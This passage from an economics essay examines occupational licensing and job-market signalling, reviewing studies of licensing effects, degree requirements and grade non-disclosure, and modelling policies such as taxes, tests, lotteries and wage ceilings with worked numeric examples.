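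Licensing boards can also fail to remove harmful workers who already have a licence. According to a podcast listing on Podfriend, the legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth argues in her 2025 book that boards keep bad workers in their jobs and good ones out.

### Jobs that only some states license

Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and 21 of the 50 states license opticians who dispense glasses. Kleiner and Soltas used differences like these to estimate the effects of licensing, with survey data on more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018. For each occupation in each state, they calculated the share of workers with a licence, then examined what happened where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state.

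Going from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and reduced employment in the occupation by 29%. It also delayed entry by about 1.1 years.

Lower employment could be good if the people who left were incompetent. To test this, Kleiner and Soltas examined customer spending. If licensing improves a service enough, customers will spend more on it in total despite the higher price. Total spending fell by about a tenth, although this estimate is imprecise. Customers seemed willing to pay more for licensed workers, but only enough to offset about 80% of the price increase. Workers also lost, because higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that the occupation created for workers and customers by about 12%.

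Under other plausible assumptions about how easily workers and customers switch between occupations, the estimated loss ranges from 8% to 22%, and some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no loss. Kleiner and Soltas infer the loss to workers from a fall in employment, but that fall shrinks to about 8% and is no longer statistically significant when they compare only similar occupations within a state.

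The people who stayed away were mainly those who change occupations often. Employment fell by 51% in the quarter of the workforce most likely to switch occupations, and hardly changed in the half least likely to switch. This makes sense because someone who expects to leave soon has less time to earn back the cost of training. But a licence screens well only if it deters harmful workers more than others, and people who change occupations often are not necessarily harmful.

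The calculation leaves out harm to third parties. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that including it would reverse their result only if each year of required training benefited third parties by at least 8.6% of the value of the service. Customers valued a year of training at about 6%. Kleiner and Soltas thought a third-party benefit that large was implausible in these occupations, but acknowledged that there was little evidence either way.

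### Do customers get better work?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World*, by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), examines transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. Customers' choices depended more on a professional's reviews than on whether the platform had verified a licence. There was some evidence that customers treated the two as substitutes, so a licence may matter more for someone who has no reviews yet. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied and demand was no higher.

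Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026) also found in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* that licensing requirements were not generally associated with better consumer ratings, and in some cases were associated with lower ones.

Defenders of licensing can reasonably reply that ratings are not a good measure of safety. A customer can tell whether an electrician was punctual and polite, but may not discover bad wiring until it causes a fire years later. Researchers have tried other measures, but many are just as indirect. *Appendix C*, a list of earlier studies compiled by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, includes one that judged accountants by how quickly their firms promoted them.

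Research on teachers has a similar weakness, but it finds an effect at the bottom of the quality distribution, where a screen ought to work. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) followed changes in state rules from 1991 to 2007 and judged teachers by how selective their colleges were. Stricter rules raised the bottom of the distribution among secondary school teachers, without significantly lowering quality in poor districts or those with many minority pupils. They also explain that some states loosened their rules over the same period because burdensome requirements can put off strong candidates as well as weak ones.

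The effect depended on the type of requirement. *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*, a summary from Stanford's SIEPR, reports that extra courses in subjects such as mathematics and English accounted for most of the effect among the 37 kinds of requirement in the data. Fees and minimum ages had little or no connection with quality, according to NCTQ, a research group on teaching. This fits the signalling model, because weak students find academic courses harder than other students do but can pay a modest fee as easily as anyone else.

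The study does not show that the excluded candidates would have taught badly, let alone done harm, since a graduate of an unselective college may be an excellent teacher.

### Licences that exclude people with criminal records

Some licences are closed to people with felony convictions, so employers can infer that a worker who holds one probably has no such record. Blair and Chung (2025), in *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, found that Black men gained the most from a licence in occupations with these restrictions. Their gains were especially large at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. This is probably because employers who cannot check for a record suspect Black men of having one more often, and the licence removes that suspicion. An early draft, Blair and Chung (2017),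 *Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps*, estimated that licensing narrowed the wage gap between Black and white men by 43%.

*A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) offers a theory of this effect. In the model, a licence raises pay more for members of groups for whom it is costlier to get, because it gives employers more information about them. Blair and Chung also show that the best cost for a licence is generally above zero. A free licence would keep nobody out, though the cost must also be finite for anyone to get one.

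A criminal record check is an unusual signal because people without a record can pass it with almost no effort and people with one cannot pass at all. It therefore wastes very little, and its value depends almost entirely on whether people with records would do harm in the job. As with other credentials, we cannot infer this from the wage premium.

### Drivers and midwives

Until May 2017, Uber drivers in Houston needed a city licence and a fingerprint background check. Texas then abolished the requirement, which let in people whom the licence had kept out. Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, compared drivers who started after the change with those who had held licences. Uber assigns trips largely by distance, so whether a passenger gets a new driver or a previously licensed one is close to chance. The new drivers differed markedly in age and experience,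 but their ratings and driving behaviour were indistinguishable from those of the licensed drivers. A comparison between New York City and New Jersey also produced no consistent evidence that licensing improved the service.

Earlier research on Houston found that licensed drivers got better ratings but did worse on safety. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that reviews such studies, rated the causal evidence in that research as low. The newer study is more convincing about everyday driving. It is less informative about assaults on passengers, which fingerprint checks are partly meant to prevent and which are too rare to affect average ratings.

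The best evidence that licensing can prevent serious harm comes from midwives. American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences in timing and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. If 700 in every 100,000 mothers would otherwise have died, that reduction would save about 50 of them. Licensing may also have modestly reduced deaths among infants.

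The laws often required midwives to train as well as pass an exam, so the lives saved could be due to better teaching, the exclusion of dangerous midwives, or both. Licensing was valuable in either case, but only excluding dangerous midwives counts as screening.

Jessica Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. These more recent licences widened the choice of midwives instead of narrowing it, and home births rose by 20% to 30%. Kiser found little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed. The increase in home births was clearest among low-risk pregnancies, so the result might not hold if these midwives attended riskier births.

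### When mistakes are rare and grave

Average findings about opticians or home repairs do not apply to surgeons or pilots. Suppose a licensed worker causes one death in every 100,000 jobs and an unlicensed worker causes two. If we value a life at $10 million, the additional risk costs $100 per job, which could easily be more than the job is worth. A researcher would need to observe more than two million jobs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study would probably find no effect even if θ_L were negative.

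Licensing is also an expensive way to prevent rare harm, because every able applicant has to pay for the licence. Suppose 1% of applicants are harmful, and an able worker produces 100 but must spend 50 to get a licence. Licensing is then worthwhile only if each harmful worker would do at least 4,950 of damage, about fifty times what an able worker produces. A careless airline pilot could do that much damage, unlike a careless florist. A cheaper check, such as a short practical test, would be worthwhile even if harmful workers did much less damage.

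Defenders of licensing also object that researchers never observe the applicants whom a licence deters, but comparisons between states do partly include them. In a state without the licence, those people are at work, and their mistakes count towards the average there. But nobody knows which workers they are, and if there are few of them, even serious mistakes may hardly change the average. This is much less of a problem in Houston, where researchers can identify the new drivers because they entered after the rule ended.

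The objection is strongest in medicine and law, which every state licenses, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas excluded such occupations from their main estimates. They found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to occupations that every state licenses, a licence there raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. But this figure is an extrapolation, and it would not show whether a doctor's licence keeps out dangerous people or ensures that doctors are well trained.

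## What could a government change in each case?

To reduce wasteful signalling, a government could hide the signal from employers, tax the rewards it brings, or give workers a cheaper way to prove their ability. The table shows surplus per head under several policies in the running example, where 40% of workers are able.

| | Sorting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Leave signalling alone (Riley outcome) | 60 | 20 |
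| Suppress the signal | 70 | 10 |
| Tax the wage of 100 by 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Forbid wages above 80 | 64 | 24 |
| Offer an accurate test that costs 20 per able worker | 62 | 32 |
| First best | 70 | 40 |

Suppressing the signal is the only change that would help where signals waste resources but hurt where they keep harmful workers out. Making exams harder would not change the outcome in either case, because candidates would still spend as much.

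### Hiding the signal

If nobody can signal, employers hire everyone. This saves effort worth 10 per head in the sorting case and 20 in the screening case, but in the screening case it also lets in workers who do damage worth 30.

The effect also depends on how many workers are able:

| Share of able workers | Effect of suppression on surplus, sorting | Effect of suppression on surplus, screening |
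|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5 | −10 |
| 40% | +10 | −10 |
| 60% | +15 | +10 |
| 80% | +20 | +30 |

If more than half of the workers are able, suppression raises surplus in both cases, so the government doesn't need to know which case it faces. That threshold assumes each less able worker destroys 50. If each destroyed 200, more than 80% of workers would have to be able.

A ban can also push workers towards a worse signal. Suppose able workers switch to one that costs less able workers only 1.25 times as much. In the sorting case, each able worker would then spend 40 instead of 25, and surplus would fall to 54. In the screening case, each would spend 80 instead of 50, and surplus would fall to 8.

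Some American business schools have come close to a ban by adopting grade non-disclosure, under which MBA students do not tell employers their grades. It was a norm among students at Stanford's business school while Spence was dean, and Harvard Business School required new students to accept it. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (Floyd, Lee and Tomar, 2022) found that non-disclosure weakened the link between students' grades and how desirable their employers were. Students under the policy also put about 4.9% less effort into a given course than comparable students without it. *Cornell Debates Grade Non-Disclosure Policy* (Poets&Quants, 2012) reports student surveys in which time spent on academic work fell by 22% over the first four years of one such policy.

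Students did not save all of that effort. The results fit Floyd and colleagues' model, in which students move effort into other activities that also signal ability. Marginal Revolution's *Grade non-disclosure agreements* (2022) quotes another of their findings, that after non-disclosure, graduates left their first employers sooner. Employers may have been choosing less well, though people also leave jobs for better offers.

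The economists Daniel Gottlieb and Kent Smetters, quoted in Poets&Quants, say students at elite schools are the most likely to adopt grade non-disclosure because recruiters value the school's name regardless of grades. The sorting model would predict this where nearly all students are able, since grades then waste the most effort and give employers the least information. But if MBA courses teach something useful, students who study less because their grades are hidden also learn less.

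### Dropping degree requirements

Many employers have stopped asking for degrees in their job advertisements. Burning Glass Institute (2024), a labour-market research group, and Harvard Business School examined about 11,300 roles from which employers had removed the requirement. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree in these roles rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The change affected fewer than one in 700 of all hires, and 37% of the firms accounted for nearly all of the increase.

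More recent results are no more encouraging. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) found that when companies removed degree requirements, the share of their hires with non-degree credentials, such as professional certificates, rose by only 2 percentage points. This differs from the share of hires without degrees, because someone can hold both a degree and a certificate. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) reports this result alongside a survey of 2,000 American employers. In the previous three years, 23% of them had removed degree requirements from some roles, but 76% still preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even when the job did not require one.

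Degree requirements may be returning. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advertising site, reported in January 2026 that 19.3% of American job postings required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier.

Governments have more control over hiring for their own jobs, though laws sometimes limit it. In *Expanding State Job Opportunities for Individuals Without a Bachelor's Degree* (2026), the Texas State Auditor's Office reviewed 336 groups of state jobs and found that laws or regulations require a degree for 31 of them.

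Employers can still see who has a degree, so none of this tests what would happen if the signal disappeared. In Spence's model, deleting a degree requirement from an advertisement changes nothing unless employers also change their beliefs about people without degrees. The small effect on hiring therefore fits both sorting and screening. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how well the extra people hired without degrees did their jobs.

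### Taxing the reward

Miller (1981), in *Incentives and the Optimally Imperfect Information Structure*, credits Spence with showing in 1974 that an income tax can correct wasteful signalling, provided the tax rate varies with income. In the running example, suppose the government takes T from anyone who earns 100 and nothing from anyone who earns less. A less able worker now gains T less by copying the able, so the effort needed to deter her falls by T. That saves each able worker T/2. The tax itself is a transfer, so surplus per head is

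- sorting: 60 + 0.2T
- screening: 20 + 0.2T

A school fee replaces effort in the same way, but the government collects the money and can give it back. If the fee is 50 and the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone, each worker ends up with 70 in the sorting case. In the screening case, able workers go from 50 to 45 and the others from 0 to 20.

A tax that is too high backfires in the screening case. When T is above 80, an able worker would be better off accepting the untaxed pooled wage of 10 than signalling. If able workers stopped signalling, employers would hire everyone and surplus would fall from 36 to 10.

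The tax does more harm if the credential teaches something. In the learning version of the example, an able worker spends 25 on study that raises her output from 50 to 100. A tax above 25 makes this study unprofitable and lowers surplus from 60 to 50. A tax of 25 would leave the study just worthwhile and still raise surplus by 5 in both the sorting and screening cases. A government unsure whether a credential teaches, sorts or screens could therefore tax it moderately with little risk.

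Miller extends Spence's argument to a government that also wants to redistribute income. In the model, education can raise productivity as well as signal it. The government sees what people earn but not how able they are. If it taxes high earners to support low earners, some able workers may choose to earn little and collect the support, which limits how much the government can redistribute.

Suppose an able worker needs one year of study to become as productive as a less able worker is after two. If employers can see productivity, she can earn the less able worker's wage after one year. If they can see only education, she has to study for two years to earn it, so she has less reason to pretend to be less able. Miller concludes that the government can do at least as well when employers cannot observe anyone's productivity and every worker has to signal. Income tax encourages people to study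 too little, while signalling encourages them to study too much. Under the best tax, able workers study the efficient amount and the others study less than is efficient.

This is a surprising defence of signalling, but it depends on a government that can design its taxes very precisely. The model also fixes working hours and assumes that a worker's productivity doesn't depend on her job, so it leaves out the harm that can result when employers can't see workers' ability and put them in the wrong jobs.

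### Replacing effort with a test

An accurate test that costs 20 per able worker would replace effort that costs each of them 25 in the sorting case and 50 in the screening case. Able workers would choose the test voluntarily. The gain would be 2 per head under sorting and 12 under screening.

As in Stiglitz's example of a certificate, a cheap test can also lower surplus in the sorting case if nobody was signalling before. If 60% of workers are able, a test costing 10 would reduce surplus from 80 to 74 in the sorting case but raise it from 40 to 54 in the screening case.

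Discrimination law limits the tests employers can use. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose aptitude tests disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had not been shown to predict job performance. The ruling also covered the company's high-school diploma requirement, so it gives credentials no special protection. But some employers may think that requiring a degree is legally safer than setting their own exam. If that caution led them to drop an accurate test, society would lose the 2 or 12 per head that the test would have gained. Dropping a test unrelated to the work would cause no such loss.

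### Employers who can judge for themselves

Some employers are better than others at assessing applicants through interviews, referrals or trial periods. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) adds these differences to Spence's model. In the model, employers who judge well hire people without credentials and make a profit, while those who judge badly rely on credentials and only break even.

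In the sorting case, an able worker keeps 75 after paying for the credential, so she will accept a job at 75 that doesn't require one. In a market with 40 able workers and 60 less able ones, an employer could offer such jobs and hire by interview, passing every able applicant and one in ten of the less able. All 60 less able workers apply, because they could earn only 50 elsewhere, and 6 of them pass. If 6 able workers also apply, the people who pass produce 75 on average and the employer breaks even. With fewer able applicants, it loses money.

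In the screening case, the employer needs to offer only 50 but must attract 12 able applicants to break even, because each hiring mistake costs more.

Employers therefore benefit from interviewing only if enough able workers skip the credential, and those workers benefit from skipping it only if enough employers interview well. Kurlat and Scheuer show that this can leave a market with several equilibria, of which everyone prefers those with less signalling. In one, all able workers signal and employers don't use their skill at judging people. This suggests a reason for governments to encourage many employers to drop degree requirements at once, since an employer who did so alone might attract few able applicants without degrees.

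The case for subsidising better interviewing is less clear. Kurlat and Scheuer compare what society gains from a small improvement in an employer's judgement with what the employer gains:

social gain / private gain = ε/g

Here g is the able workers' cost advantage, and ε, which is always above 1, is the percentage increase in able workers who skip signalling when demand for workers rises by 1%. When g is 2, employers invest too little in judging applicants if ε is above 2 and too much if ε is below 2.

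Employers may also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise some able workers. In that version of the model, able workers who are easy to recognise skip the credential, but the hardest to recognise still need it. Better interviewing may therefore leave people with unusual backgrounds dependent on credentials.

### Drawing lots

When places are scarce, a government can assign them at random instead of letting people compete. Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008), study how to allocate places when people can compete only by wasting time or effort. If a place is worth 100 to one person and 50 to another, the first has to waste effort worth 50 to win it, for a net gain of 50. A lottery wastes no effort and yields 75 on average. If the place is worth only 20 to the second person, competition yields 80 and a lottery yields 60. The lottery is better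 whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower one.

A designer who doesn't know how much each person values a place has to rely on the distribution of those values. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, which at any value v is how common values close to v are among people who value a place at v or more.

- If the hazard rate rises with v, a lottery is best. This is the case when values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. With two candidates, a lottery yields 50 on average and competition 33.
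- If the hazard rate falls as v rises, competition is best, because a few people value the place far more than the rest do. As a simple illustration, suppose each of two candidates has a one-in-ten chance of valuing the place at 100 and otherwise values it at 0. A lottery yields 10 on average and competition 18.

If the hazard rate rises over some values and falls over others, the best method is to group some values together and draw lots within each group. This is similar to an exam that treats all scores within a band as equal.

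*What money can't buy* (Condorelli, 2012) finds the same pattern when the places differ in quality. If hazard rates rise and the designer can tell some groups of people apart, the best places should go to those who can be expected to value them most. The best method ranks people the same way however scarce the places are. So crowding alone is not a reason to replace a contest with a lottery, even though a contest with more candidates wastes a larger share of the prize.

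Both papers measure what a place is worth to the person who gets it, but in a job the output matters too. Suppose there are only 40 jobs for every 100 workers, and each pays what employers expect the worker to produce. A less able worker who doesn't get a job now gets nothing even in the sorting case, so able workers have to spend 50 each to stand out.

| | Sorting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Able workers compete through effort | 20 | 20 |
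| Lottery among all workers | 28 | 4 |

A lottery is better than costly signals when every worker is productive, but much worse when some workers do harm. In that case, a government could use a cheap safety test to exclude dangerous candidates and choose among the rest by lottery.

### Giving employers partial information

A government that runs an education system can also choose how much it reveals about workers' ability. Lee and Yoo (2026) show in *Optimal Education Design* that if the share of able workers is fixed, revealing nothing is better than revealing everything. Their model has only productive workers, so this is the sorting result again. The result changes when people can decide whether to become able.

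To see why, suppose everyone starts out producing 50 and can learn to produce 100. Learning costs each person a different amount, spread evenly between 0 and 50. Higher education teaches nothing, but the effort it requires is half as burdensome for skilled people as for unskilled people.

| | No information | Full information | Best partial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who become skilled | 0 | 50% | 33% |
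| Share of skilled people who enter higher education | – | 100% | 75% |
| Cost of higher education to a skilled person | – | 25 | 22 |
| Surplus per head | 50 | 56.3 | 58.3 |

Without information, skilled people would earn no more than others, so nobody learns a skill. With full information, half of the population learns one, but they must all also put effort into the signal. The best system admits only three quarters of skilled people to higher education, chosen at random. The rest take basic education alongside the unskilled and raise average pay there to about 56. Because unskilled people now gain less by copying the skilled, higher education can require less effort.

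Fewer people become skilled under this system, but the savings on signalling are worth more than the skills lost. Near full information, persuading one more person to learn means raising the effort required of everyone who already goes to university. Lee and Yoo call this the information-cost trap. If employers could learn everyone's skill at no cost, all workers would become skilled and surplus would be 75, well above what even the best education system achieves.

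Lee and Yoo suggest a way to tell whether a country has too much higher education. When standards are high, expansion probably helps if few people have degrees, but probably hurts if many already do. In 2023, 69.7% of South Koreans aged 25 to 34 had a tertiary qualification, compared with 51.8% of Americans. Across rich countries, the share of graduates and the share in longer programmes have both tended to rise, which Lee and Yoo see as a reason to ask whether education has expanded too far.

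This evidence is weak because longer programmes may teach more. The policy would also be hard to maintain, since skilled people who lost the draw for university would look for another way to prove themselves. If unskilled workers did harm, the policy could fail altogether, because employers might refuse to hire anyone with only basic education, leaving the skilled people in that group without work.

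### Limiting what employers can pay

A wage ceiling also reduces the reward for signalling. With a ceiling of 80, an able worker in the sorting case spends 15 on effort instead of 25. The ceiling has the same effect on surplus as a tax of 20 on the wage of 100, except that employers keep the 20 that the government would have collected.

Han, Sam and Shin (2024), in *Monotone Equilibrium Design for Matching Markets with Signaling*, study such limits in a market where both workers and firms differ in quality. Under a wage ceiling, the best workers all choose the same signal, because a stronger one could not raise their pay. They save effort, but employers can no longer tell them apart, so some end up at lower-quality firms. This mismatch does more harm when firms differ more in quality, so the ceiling should then be higher. Han and colleagues suggest that this may be why governments rarely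 impose wage ceilings. Swiss voters rejected one in 2013, with 34.7% in favour.

A minimum wage keeps the least productive workers out, but in this model it also raises pay for everyone who remains in the market. Han and colleagues find that a wide range of minimum wages can raise overall welfare if the government cares much more about workers than about firms. The result is less favourable in the running example, where, if able workers signal, a minimum wage of 60 reduces surplus from 60 to 20 because it shuts out productive workers and doubles the effort needed to stand out.

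### When there is only one employer

Able workers signal their ability because employers compete for them. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2022) shows that a sole employer should not ask for a costly credential if people who find the job easier also tend to find the credential easier.

Suppose the strain of the job is equivalent to losing 10 for an able worker and 20 for a less able one. In the screening case, a sole employer can offer a wage slightly above 10. Able workers accept, less able workers refuse, and surplus is 0.4 × 90 = 36. Competing employers would bid the wage up to 100, which would attract everyone. Able workers would then each have to spend 40 on effort to stand out, reducing the surplus to 20.

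In the sorting case, the sole employer hires everyone at a wage of 20. Surplus is 54, compared with 44 when employers compete and able workers signal.

This is a poor argument for reducing competition, because the employer takes most of the surplus. It is more useful to a government that is the main employer in an occupation, such as policing or teaching in some countries. Such a government may need costly credentials less than private employers do. But the result weakens if its staff can easily find work elsewhere, and it can reverse if the people best suited to a job find the credential unusually hard to get.

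### What a government needs to know

A government most needs to know whether less able workers would produce more in the job than elsewhere. When the alternative is worth 0, the answer depends on the sign of θ_L. If 40% of workers are able, suppressing the signal raises surplus by 10 per head under sorting and lowers it by 10 under screening, so it raises expected surplus only if sorting is more likely. If 20% are able, the gain under sorting falls to 5 while the loss under screening stays at 10, so sorting must be more than twice as likely as screening. Where able workers already signal, a moderate tax or a cheap test is less risky because either one raises surplus under both sorting and screening.

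The share of able workers, λ, is easier to estimate. If all able workers and no others hold the credential, λ equals the share of people who hold it. If some able people cannot afford the credential or are refused admission, λ is higher than that share.

Nobody can infer the sign of θ_L from such figures, because employers don't hire less able workers in the screening case. A government could find out by waiving the credential for a random selection of its own vacancies and measuring what the new employees produce. In the running example, 100 less able recruits would increase output by 5,000 under sorting and reduce it by 5,000 under screening, so the trial would easily distinguish the two cases. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, a trial of that size would probably not detect it, and a larger one could be too dangerous to run.
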